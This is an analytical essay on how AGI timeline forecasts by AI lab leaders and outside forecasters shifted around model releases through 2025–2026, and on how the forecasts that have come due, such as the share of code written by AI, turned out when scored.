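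Anthropic's forecast didn't move after GPT-5. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, notes that Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly its March forecast. GPT-5 was a competitor's model and performed about in line with past trends, so Anthropic had little reason to change its date. Altman's forecasts from before and after the release again can't be compared, because in June he had called superintelligence "close" without saying how close.

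Amodei's forecasts before and after Opus 4.5 are the only pair in which the speaker is known to have cited the new model. In January 2026 he mentioned its score on METR's measure of task length, but his date moved slightly later. That would make sense if he had already expected a model about that good by then. The two forecasts are also 13 months apart, and o3 and GPT-5 came out in between.

Whether Amodei's forecast moved earlier or later after the release of Mythos Preview depends on which of his two early-2026 ranges is the baseline. Hassabis's forecasts don't allow a clear before-and-after comparison either, because he gave two different ranges in the same week in February. In May he settled on about 2030 and cited AI agents in general as the reason.

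After Astra's launch, OpenAI kept its date for an automated researcher and supported it mostly with data from earlier models. Hassabis brought his forecast forward by about 14 months but cited no evidence for the change. Astra may not be the reason, because Anthropic had also released Opus 5 since his June forecast and he had changed jobs. Brockman suggested that AGI had arrived, but he had no earlier dated forecast to compare this with. Altman, Amodei and Musk gave no comparable forecasts after the launch.

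Only Hassabis clearly moved his forecast earlier, and he did so twice. But his dates also vary without any release. In February 2026 he gave two ranges whose late ends were three years apart. His 14-month move in October was much smaller than that. His 69-month move was larger, but he reversed most of it within two months. A fuller search of interviews might find pairs of forecasts made closer together, but the pairs here give no good evidence that a particular release moved a lab leader's date.

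### Outside forecasters

Forecasters outside the labs give more precise dates and explain them better. FutureSearch found that most of the forecasters it follows moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved their dates later, including Peter Wildeford and the community of the forecasting site Metaculus, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, including FutureSearch's author.

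FutureSearch's chart shows Amodei, among others, moving his forecast later during 2025. The chart rounds dates, so his "late 2025" forecast may be one he made in January 2026, after Opus 4.5 was released.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has the most detailed record. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have given for AGI, with their reasons. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two rows come from the group's later updates.

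| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results from a forecasting model; better scores than expected on a research test |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: the finished model's results |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: agreement with another forecaster's analysis. Lifland: corrections to the model |
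| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than in the scenario. Lifland: first results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in task length; Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New ways of estimating progress |

Many of these revisions came from changes to the forecasting model and had little to do with any release. One correction in the new model accounted for AI research getting harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, and 80,000 Hours reports that this alone pushed the group's dates back by one to two years. In February 2025, two months after the o3 demonstration that had excited many others, Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back, partly because he had intuitively factored in a slowdown in pretraining (the first and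 largest stage of training).

Press coverage exaggerated the change. Lifland and colleagues complain that the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old *most likely* year, 2027, with the output of a newer model that used median settings. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, so starting from 2027 adds about a year to the apparent delay.

One model, Opus 4.6, helped move a forecast date in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person three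 years, but he cut that to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings of task length, or six months at his estimate of four months per doubling. His impression of Opus 4.6 could therefore account for about a third of the shift in his median.

The group was more cautious about Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated speed-up that programmers got from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain over working without AI therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Mythos was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore treats it as if it had arrived later, when the trend predicted, which lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. The group's AGI dates moved only slightly earlier in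 August. Even that change is hard to interpret, because the group now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Excluding a deliberate slowdown makes the dates earlier even if the forecasters' views of the technology stay the same.

On Metaculus, the median for strong AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later, a shift of 28 months, according to 80,000 Hours. Lifland's median moved later by a similar amount over the year, and Kokotajlo's by somewhat more. The Metaculus shift is small compared with how much earlier the median had become since 2020, when it was about 2070, as Sarma and colleagues report.

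### Swinging dates and a steady index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one score for each model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. Globaia explains that Epoch sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and that a score is meaningful only in comparison with another model's.

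On this index, the best models have improved at a fairly constant rate since 2024. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives about 15 points a year from April 2024, up from about 8 before. GPT-5, which many people considered a failure, scored 7.3 points higher than o1 less than eight months later. That is about 11 points a year, which is below the trend, but the margin of error on o1's score is large enough that it could account for the difference.

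Forecasters who equated AGI with a fixed score on the index would have had no reason to change their dates while the trend held. At the start of 2025, the Metaculus median was six and a half years away, or 91 points at 14 points a year. After a year of normal progress, 77 points would remain. To then expect AGI in November 2033, forecasters would have to think that progress was about to slow to roughly 10 points a year. If they expected the rate to hold, they would have to think that AGI required a score 32 points higher than they had thought, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nothing in the index suggested either, so the move to a later date looks like an overreaction. The return to earlier dates in 2026 adds to that suspicion, because the AI Futures Project still put the index's growth at 15 points a year in August.

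80,000 Hours made this criticism in February 2026, writing that the mood had probably overshot when it turned calm in 2025 and was probably overshooting again in the other direction. If so, forecasts should have moved later over the following months, but so far they haven't. In April, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier, and in August it moved it slightly earlier again. Wiblin said in July that his own forecast had shortened by about a year in 2026.

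Forecasters also revised their dates for reasons that the index didn't measure. In 2025 many of them came to believe that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer thinking time. Developers could go from no thinking time to a minute per question, but the world didn't have enough chips to go from one minute to 100. On that view, a score could rise on trend even as developers ran out of ways to raise it further. An analysis by Redwood Research then found that the cost of AI had stayed at around 3 percent of the cost of a human doing the same task, even as the tasks grew longer. Wiblin, who had relied on the earlier argument in January, largely withdrew it in July.

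A release can also determine whether a model is usable for a particular kind of work. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to get right. Two months later, after trying new ones, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. The index rose steadily, with no jump at that point, but a small gain in reliability can matter a great deal on a long task. If an agent's success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.5 percent, for example, its chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 37 to 61 percent.

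Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Erdil expects AGI to take several decades, and the two differ crucially in how far they think benchmark scores measure progress toward human-level AI. Patel (2025) doubted that companies could get ordinary humanlike work out of language models, because the models don't keep learning on the job. A forecaster who shares that doubt should react strongly to a model that does keep learning on the job, but hardly at all to a few more points on the index.

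This reply works better for some revisions than for others. Opus 4.5 was good evidence that agents could handle long programming projects, but much weaker evidence about continual learning, where Wiblin saw no progress. 80,000 Hours suggests models may have become useful enough for ordinary workplaces, which would cause a burst of adoption even if the technology was improving no faster than before. In that case, forecasts of when AI will automate coding should have moved more than forecasts of AGI, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved both by about a year and a half.

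The index's growth may be less steady than it looks. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index's points to IQ points, whose spacing depends on how the test's designers set up the scale, so a straight line need not mean that ability grows by equal amounts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a new statistical method for the index from November 2026, so scores published before and after the change may not be comparable. METR's assessment that month found that scores at one lab, Anthropic, had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, partly in models the public had not seen. If METR is right, the forecasters who moved their dates earlier in 2026 may have reacted to a real acceleration that public scores did not yet show.

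### Why revisions should not be predictable

FutureSearch's author writes that good Bayesians, people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update. If a forecaster already knows that next month's model will make her more confident, she should be more confident today. Suppose she thinks the model has a chance *q* of being impressive. Her present probability that AGI will arrive by some date should then be

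P(now) = q × P(if impressive) + (1 − q) × P(if ordinary)

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave AI a 25 percent chance of being able to carry out all AI research and development by the start of 2029. He also saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant models completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. GPT-5 reached that success rate only on tasks of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his 25 percent to about 15, and his probability for the start of 2033 from 50 percent to 45.

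GPT-5 was on trend, but that still gave forecasters who had put some weight on a much faster trend reason to push their dates back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster starts the year thinking there is a 30 percent chance that AI is on the faster trend. She gives full automation by 2029 a 60 percent chance if it is and a 10 percent chance if it isn't, or 25 percent overall. If ordinary progress by August lowers her probability of the faster trend to 10 percent, her forecast falls to 15 percent.

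She could have known in January that a fall was likely. Say she expected ordinary progress with a probability of 75 percent, and spectacular progress, which would have raised her forecast to 55 percent, with a probability of 25 percent. The average of her possible August forecasts is 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 55, or 25 percent, which is where she started. So the rule doesn't require revisions in each direction to be equally common. A careful forecaster can move later three times out of four, provided that the rarer moves in the other direction are large enough to balance them. (The rule holds exactly for probabilities and for average dates, and only roughly for medians.)

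The rule also limits how much a forecaster should move in total. If she squares each change in her probability and adds up the squares until the question is settled, the sum should average p(1 − p), where *p* is her starting probability. For a starting probability of 25 percent, that is 0.1875. A move of ten percentage points adds 0.01, so she could make 18 such moves and still be below the average. By this measure, one or two reversals in a year are normal. To show overreaction, critics would need to find a forecaster whose probability moved far more than this, or whose moves an outsider could have predicted.

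Some forecasters' revisions do look predictable. Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being earlier would have been 3 percent. This suggests he was reacting too little to each piece of news. He has said that he started from a rule of thumb that people in AI are biased toward early dates, and that he revised his forecast in 2024 partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI early. Musk's date moves predictably later, because he keeps forecasting that AI will surpass all of humanity in about five years.

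Prediction markets may have a similar problem around launches. Sarma and colleagues write that several often shift quickly to earlier dates after major model releases. Traders know that labs will release better models, so the price should already reflect ordinary improvements. If a market's date reliably moved earlier at each launch, traders would be underestimating progress beforehand or overreacting on the day. If the date still ended the year later than it began, as it did on Metaculus in 2025, it must have moved later between launches by more than it moved earlier at them.

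The AI Futures Project said that a year of new data should, on average, make its forecasts more certain. But uncertainty can grow if the evidence points to later dates, because the probability then spreads over more years.

FutureSearch's finding that everyone moved to earlier dates in early 2026 is consistent with the rule, which concerns one person's revisions over time. People who all see the same surprising news should all move the same way. Near the end of his post, though, the author admits that he feels he knows which direction he will update next, which by his own reasoning means he should have updated already.

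### Launches and small samples

Executives talk most about AGI when they are promoting a new model, so the first forecast after a launch often comes within days, while the last one before it may be many months old. A launch also changes what executives want to emphasize, and a more optimistic tone can be mistaken for an earlier forecast date when the speaker gives only a range.

People outside the labs also use model launches as occasions to publish updated forecasts. Greenblatt put GPT-5 in the title of his post, but Redwood Research later published his clarification that the release had prompted him to write up an update based mostly on the rest of the year's evidence. Someone applying the before-and-after test to the title alone would have attributed to GPT-5 a change that had been building for months.

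Labs now release models so often that comparing two forecasts rarely shows the effect of a single model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February 2026, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 twelve days later. Someone who gives a forecast twice a year will see several releases between one forecast and the next.

The forecasters also influence one another, read the same posts and use the same models, so fifteen forecasters provide far fewer than fifteen independent tests of how a release changes expectations. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt, whose analysis he recommended, and later gave longer doubling times for coding speed-ups partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland.

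Forecasts can move without any news. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research. The commenter then moved to a slightly later date after thinking about it more carefully, and said these views weren't very stable.

Asking the same people on fixed dates would prevent model launches from affecting when they give forecasts. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said it was tentatively planning quarterly updates. It published the second in mid-August and called it "Q2.5" because it was late. By late November the AI Futures Project (2026) had not published another, so it had no revised forecast from after Astra.

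## How the forecasts that have come due turned out

By December 2026, Musk's date for AI smarter than any single human had passed, and the period in which Anthropic expected powerful AI to arrive had begun. The other forecasts that had come due, or would by the end of the year, were about smaller steps, such as agents joining the workforce or AI writing most code. These show how well lab leaders judge the pace of progress over a few months or a couple of years, but not when AGI will arrive.

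No speaker said in advance what would count as their forecast being fulfilled or failing, so each forecast gets two readings here. The strict reading takes the words at face value and applies them to the whole industry unless the speaker named a company. The generous reading resolves every hedge and ambiguity in the speaker's favor.

| Forecast | Deadline | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
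| Altman: agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Missed | Met |
| Amodei: AI writes 90 percent of code | 10 September 2025 | Missed | Missed at Anthropic, unless throwaway scripts count |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | 10 March 2026 | Missed | Cannot fail, because of "may" |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed | Missed, unless breadth of knowledge is enough |
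| OpenAI: AI research intern | End of September 2026 | Unproven | Met |
| OpenAI: very small discoveries | End of 2026 | Met | Met |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | About the end of March 2027 | Open | Open |

### Agents in the workforce

In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". "Might" and "first" set a very low bar, but the second part of the forecast still requires output to change noticeably at more than one company.

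According to Wiblin, agents became reliable enough for large programming projects only in the last weeks of 2025. Anthropic was ahead of most companies. Its staff thought Claude was making them 20 to 40 percent faster that autumn, according to figures Redwood Research took from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 technical report. If the staff were right, output had changed materially at one company, but that company makes agents and has a strong incentive to use them. AI Forecast Ledger grades the forecast as missed, which is fair on the strict reading. The generous reading requires only that a few agents do useful paid work.

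Agents took on much more work at Anthropic in the next few months. In March 2026 they worked more hours than the human staff for the first time, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* In April the value of Claude's work inside the company, at the prices customers pay, overtook the monthly payroll, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported from Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. (The payroll figure leaves out pay in shares.)

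Both measures overstate the agents' contribution. Agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. By August, they were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them, but if those hours include waiting, every six contain little more than one hour of activity. Customer prices are also well above cost. Wiblin puts Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at over 70 percent, so work worth as much as the payroll at customer prices would cost the company less than a third of the payroll.

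### The share of code written by AI

Amodei forecast on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code "in three to six months", or by September at the latest. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In the same answer he said that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

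He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Ryan Greenblatt supplied criteria in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He counted code that Anthropic merges into its shared codebase, for work that its employees do or might otherwise have done. He left out training data and code that models produce during their own training.

Greenblatt considered it charitable to apply the forecast only to Anthropic. A commenter on Jessica Taylor's list of predictions doubted this, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies that do routine work that varies little from old patterns. But Anthropic's staff have the easiest access to Claude and extra reasons to use it, so testing the forecast there was at least favourable to it.

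Greenblatt estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Including single-use scripts would have brought the company's figure closer to 90 percent than to 50, but few people count them when they talk about how much code an engineer has written.

Amodei nevertheless defended his forecast. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". That qualification is close to Greenblatt's account and means the forecast had failed for the company as a whole.

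The share kept rising after the deadline.

| When | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| October 2025 | About 50 percent | Merged code, by Greenblatt's estimate |
| January 2026 | 70 to 90 percent | Code across the company |
| May 2026 | More than 80 percent | Merged code |
| September 2026 | More than 90 percent | "Contributions" to the codebase |

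The January figure comes from Fortune (2026), and the May 2026 and early 2025 figures come from Anthropic. The September figure comes from the company's listing prospectus. Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution" in the prospectus, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, so it could be a line, a change or a set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't disclose there how much of the code goes into use without human edits, and it warns investors that no outside party has verified several of its operating figures.

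Other companies were further behind. In April 2026, Google put AI's share of its new code at 75 percent, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026). Respondents to a survey by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42 percent of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports 47 percent, from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but all these figures are well below 90 percent.

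In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote that he expected most of the industry to reach similar levels "in the coming months", Fortune reported. That forecast also looks too early. In April 2025 Zuckerberg made a more modest forecast that AI would "maybe" do half the development on one project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Outsiders can hardly check a forecast about a single project inside Meta.

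### How late the code forecast was

The lateness ratio compares the time an event actually took with the time the forecast allowed, both counted from the day of the forecast:

lateness ratio = time taken / time allowed

A ratio of 1 means the event arrived on the deadline, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long. Amodei allowed at most six months. In May 2026, fourteen months after he spoke, Anthropic reported a share of more than 80 percent and would presumably have said so if it had passed 90, so the ratio is above 14/6, or about 2.3, even for Anthropic alone. If the September figure counts the same thing, the share passed 90 percent within about eighteen months, and the ratio is at most about 3.

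Using the middle of Amodei's range, four and a half months, raises the ratio of actual to forecast time to between 3.1 and 4. The result also depends on which code is counted. If throwaway scripts count, Amodei may have been roughly on time. Across the industry, AI wasn't yet writing 90 percent of code on the figures available in October 2026, nineteen months after the forecast. Even measured against the full six months, that ratio was at least 3.2 and rising.

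Greenblatt was also slightly optimistic. In October 2025 he expected the event to take 9 to 15 months in all, and it arrived at the end of that range or later.

The forecast that AI "may" write essentially all code by March 2026 is hard to score because it stated only a possibility. Anthropic as a whole had not reached that point, but some individuals had, including an Anthropic employee who said in the company's June document that they had last written code about five months earlier.

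Even a share of 90 percent would be less dramatic than it sounds, because AI can raise its share by adding code without replacing any that people write. Suppose an engineer goes on writing as much by hand as before while AI brings the total to *n* times its old level. Then

AI's share = 1 − 1/n

If an engineer types as much code as before while total output grows tenfold, AI's share of the code reaches 90 percent. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The same calculation puts AI's share at 87.5 percent, which fits the figure for May.

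The prospectus reports a much larger increase for the third quarter, to more than 45 times the 2024 average. On the same assumption, Claude's share would be about 98 percent. Output per engineer probably didn't grow more than fivefold in a single quarter, so the two figures may measure different things. One is for code merged by the typical engineer, while the other is an average for code "contributed".

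Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90 percent of the code would work less than twice as fast, because AI makes it so easy to produce low-value code. One of his readers expected at least a fourfold gain, reasoning that good companies review code before merging it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was about fourfold, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

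### Smarter than any single human

In March 2024 Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which implies a more than even chance of this happening by the end of 2025. The natural test is whether anyone was still clearly more intelligent than the best AI then.

Many AI systems were unreliable, even at simple tasks. According to Epoch AI, the best system at the end of 2025 completed 72.6 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, which are short computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document.

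AI did better in mathematics. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, earning 35 points out of 42 and a gold medal. But a few students solved all six, so AI was not ahead of every human even in one of its best subjects.

Taylor, who posts as jessicata, judged the forecast "mostly false" and added that "jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult", meaning that AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Even if a single model in 2025 knew more law, medicine and programming than any person, that would not make the forecast true, because Musk did not predict that AI would know more than anyone.

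### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the goal it set in October 2025 of building an AI "research intern", which it described as a system for well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Outsiders have little to test, because OpenAI both wrote this description and judged that it had met the goal.

Over half of the agents' successes needed human help even on tasks that take a person four to eight hours, which are shorter than tasks of a few days. If the need for help arises at a constant rate and at most half of six-hour tasks are completed without it, then at most about 6 percent of 24-hour tasks would be (0.5⁴). The true figure in September may have been higher, since OpenAI's data cover the previous months and mostly earlier models. The figure also excludes tasks the agents failed.

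On the other hand, OpenAI forecast only an "intern" and never promised that the system would work alone. A student intern who needed help a few times during a three-day task would be doing well, so the generous verdict is reasonable. To test the forecast strictly, outside researchers would have to choose a set of tasks lasting several days, then count how many the system completed and how often someone had to step in.

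### Very small discoveries

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "in 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries". For this forecast to hold, an AI has to find something new and true, even if it is minor.

By July 2026 OpenAI had announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Wiblin counts this result among the year's main pieces of evidence about AGI. In October, according to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI cautioned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

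A proof that passes in Lean is valid whether or not one trusts the model that wrote it. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim, that the result is new and that it is worth knowing, and they will need time to do this for hundreds of papers. But OpenAI forecast only "very small" discoveries, so one minor result that passes these checks would make the forecast correct.

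If this forecast was wrong, it was too cautious. The disproof of a central conjecture is more than a very small discovery, and may already count among the "more significant discoveries" that OpenAI expected in 2028 and beyond. However, AI can check its own work most easily in mathematics. If OpenAI meant science in general, laboratory examples would also be needed to confirm the forecast.

### Anthropic's window, criterion by criterion

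Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House listed four abilities that it expected AI to have by late 2026 or early 2027.

| Criterion | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines | New results in mathematics; nothing comparable in most other fields | Not shown |
| Uses every interface open to a person doing digital work | Agents operate computers, but Astra still failed over a quarter of tasks on OSWorld 2.0 | Mostly met |
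| Reasons alone through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks | Half of 16-hour tasks on METR's tests; nothing reliable on longer ones | Met for hours, not shown for weeks |
| Interfaces with the physical world | Agents have dealt with suppliers and staff through a computer | Met on a loose reading |

Another commenter on Taylor's list noted that the first criterion is easy to misread. Anthropic claimed only that AI could do work that takes Nobel laureates hours, days or perhaps weeks, not that it could make Nobel-level discoveries, which take years. That makes the criterion considerably easier to meet, though AI would still have to meet it in most disciplines.

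Greenblatt proposed a harder test in late 2025, based on Amodei's longer description. He thought powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all AI research, the remote part of scientific research at any one laboratory in most fields, and most office jobs that people can do remotely. He would call Anthropic's forecast false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027, about three months after the forecast window ends. He gave the forecast a 6 percent chance.

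The first of his tests is the easiest for Anthropic to judge, and AI wasn't passing it in the autumn of 2026, when people still directed the company's research. In its listing documents, Anthropic expected future systems, not its present ones, to dramatically speed up progress, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", the company's name for having each Claude help build the next, as its core business plan, though fully automating that work is still only a plan.

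Greenblatt also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what the world should look like along the way.

| Date | What his timeline required | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most day-long tasks | Researchers at Anthropic reported about four times the output |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks | At least 16 hours at 50 percent success on METR's tests |
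| September 2026 | Engineers about 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks of many months | In August Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development |
| December 2026 | AI automates virtually all research engineering | In August none of that work was free of human involvement |

Anthropic was ahead of this timeline in March, if the staff poll is right. By June it had probably fallen behind on the length of tasks its models could complete, though METR's tests are too short to be sure. Full automation was still a long way off in late summer. A large jump in the winter could close the gap, but nothing in the public record of December 2026 shows one.

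Greenblatt underestimated the pace of progress. Based on METR's data, he expected models to reach a 16-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached it about eight months earlier. Even so, the forecast he doubted looks likely to fail.

Amodei's own forecast from the same month was later than his company's. He told the Council on Foreign Relations he was 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields in "another two years, three years, maybe four years". That range runs from March 2027 to March 2029, so it begins just as Anthropic's range ends.

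### Scoring a stated probability

A forecast with a probability can't simply be right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that AI would build its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028. He will score (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, if it happens and (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36, if it doesn't.

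Clark also gave a probability of about 30 percent for "by 2027". If that means by the end of 2027, his two forecasts together can turn out in three ways.

| When the event happens | Score on 30 percent | Score on 60 percent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.325 |
| During 2028 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| Later or never | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.225 |

Clark would score worst if the event came early, even though that would seem to confirm his bold view of AI. If his probabilities are exactly right, he should expect an average Brier score of 0.225, barely better than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50 percent. A single pair of forecasts is therefore almost no help in judging his skill. If the event has not happened by 2029, that outcome will favour a rival who said 40 percent over Clark by only 1.5 to 1.

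Most of the forecasts in this section came without a probability, so a scorer has to guess one. Greenblatt supposed that Amodei's "three to six months" meant about a 65 percent chance within six months, which gives the missed forecast a Brier score of 0.42. He thought that his own doubts would have scored "a little over 1 bit" better than Amodei's forecast, which means giving slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened. A 65 percent forecast leaves 35 percent for a miss, so Greenblatt must have had in mind a probability of a miss somewhat above 70 percent.

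### How others' records compare

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted one as correct. That was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The three settled forecasts by lab leaders were all wrong: Altman's on agents, Amodei's on code, and Musk's on AI smarter than any human.

Three misses are limited evidence of poor forecasting, since three independent forecasts with even chances of coming true would all miss one time in eight. The Ledger also favors the most prominent predictions, and its eleven entries leave out OpenAI's correct but less prominent forecast of very small discoveries.

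Taylor found that the predictions about 2025 that she evaluated "mostly overestimate" advances in AI. Of the eleven in her latest list, eight overestimated progress. One forecaster thought a model would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but the best score was 37.2 percent. Another gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Taylor herself underestimated the models, predicting that they would keep failing a word puzzle that they learned to solve. She cautions that her list over-represents people who expect impressive AI.

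Epoch AI's study avoids much of this problem because its 421 participants answered the same questions, which the organizers had set before anyone knew the results. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. An added column in the table shows the actual gain over the year divided by the gain the median participant forecast.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Actual gain / forecast gain |
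|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
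| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The median forecaster overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks. Some participants already knew that OpenAI's o3 had scored 71.7 percent on that benchmark, and progress from that score was only 56 percent of what they forecast. The starting figure for revenue was several months old, so part of the growth that surprised forecasters had already happened. Even so, the three companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, while many participants had based their forecasts on revenue doubling or tripling each year.

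They also underestimated how far OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. They gave a 60 percent chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. The Brier scores for these forecasts average 0.26, about the same as giving each outcome a 50 percent chance.

The participants did better than the lab leaders partly because they had easier questions. Each benchmark had a known starting score and a recent trend to extend. Taking the median of hundreds of answers also cancels many individual mistakes. Amodei and Musk each picked an event and a date in the middle of a conversation or a post. In Epoch AI's results, participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as the rest, so people who expect AGI soon don't always expect too much in the next twelve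 months.

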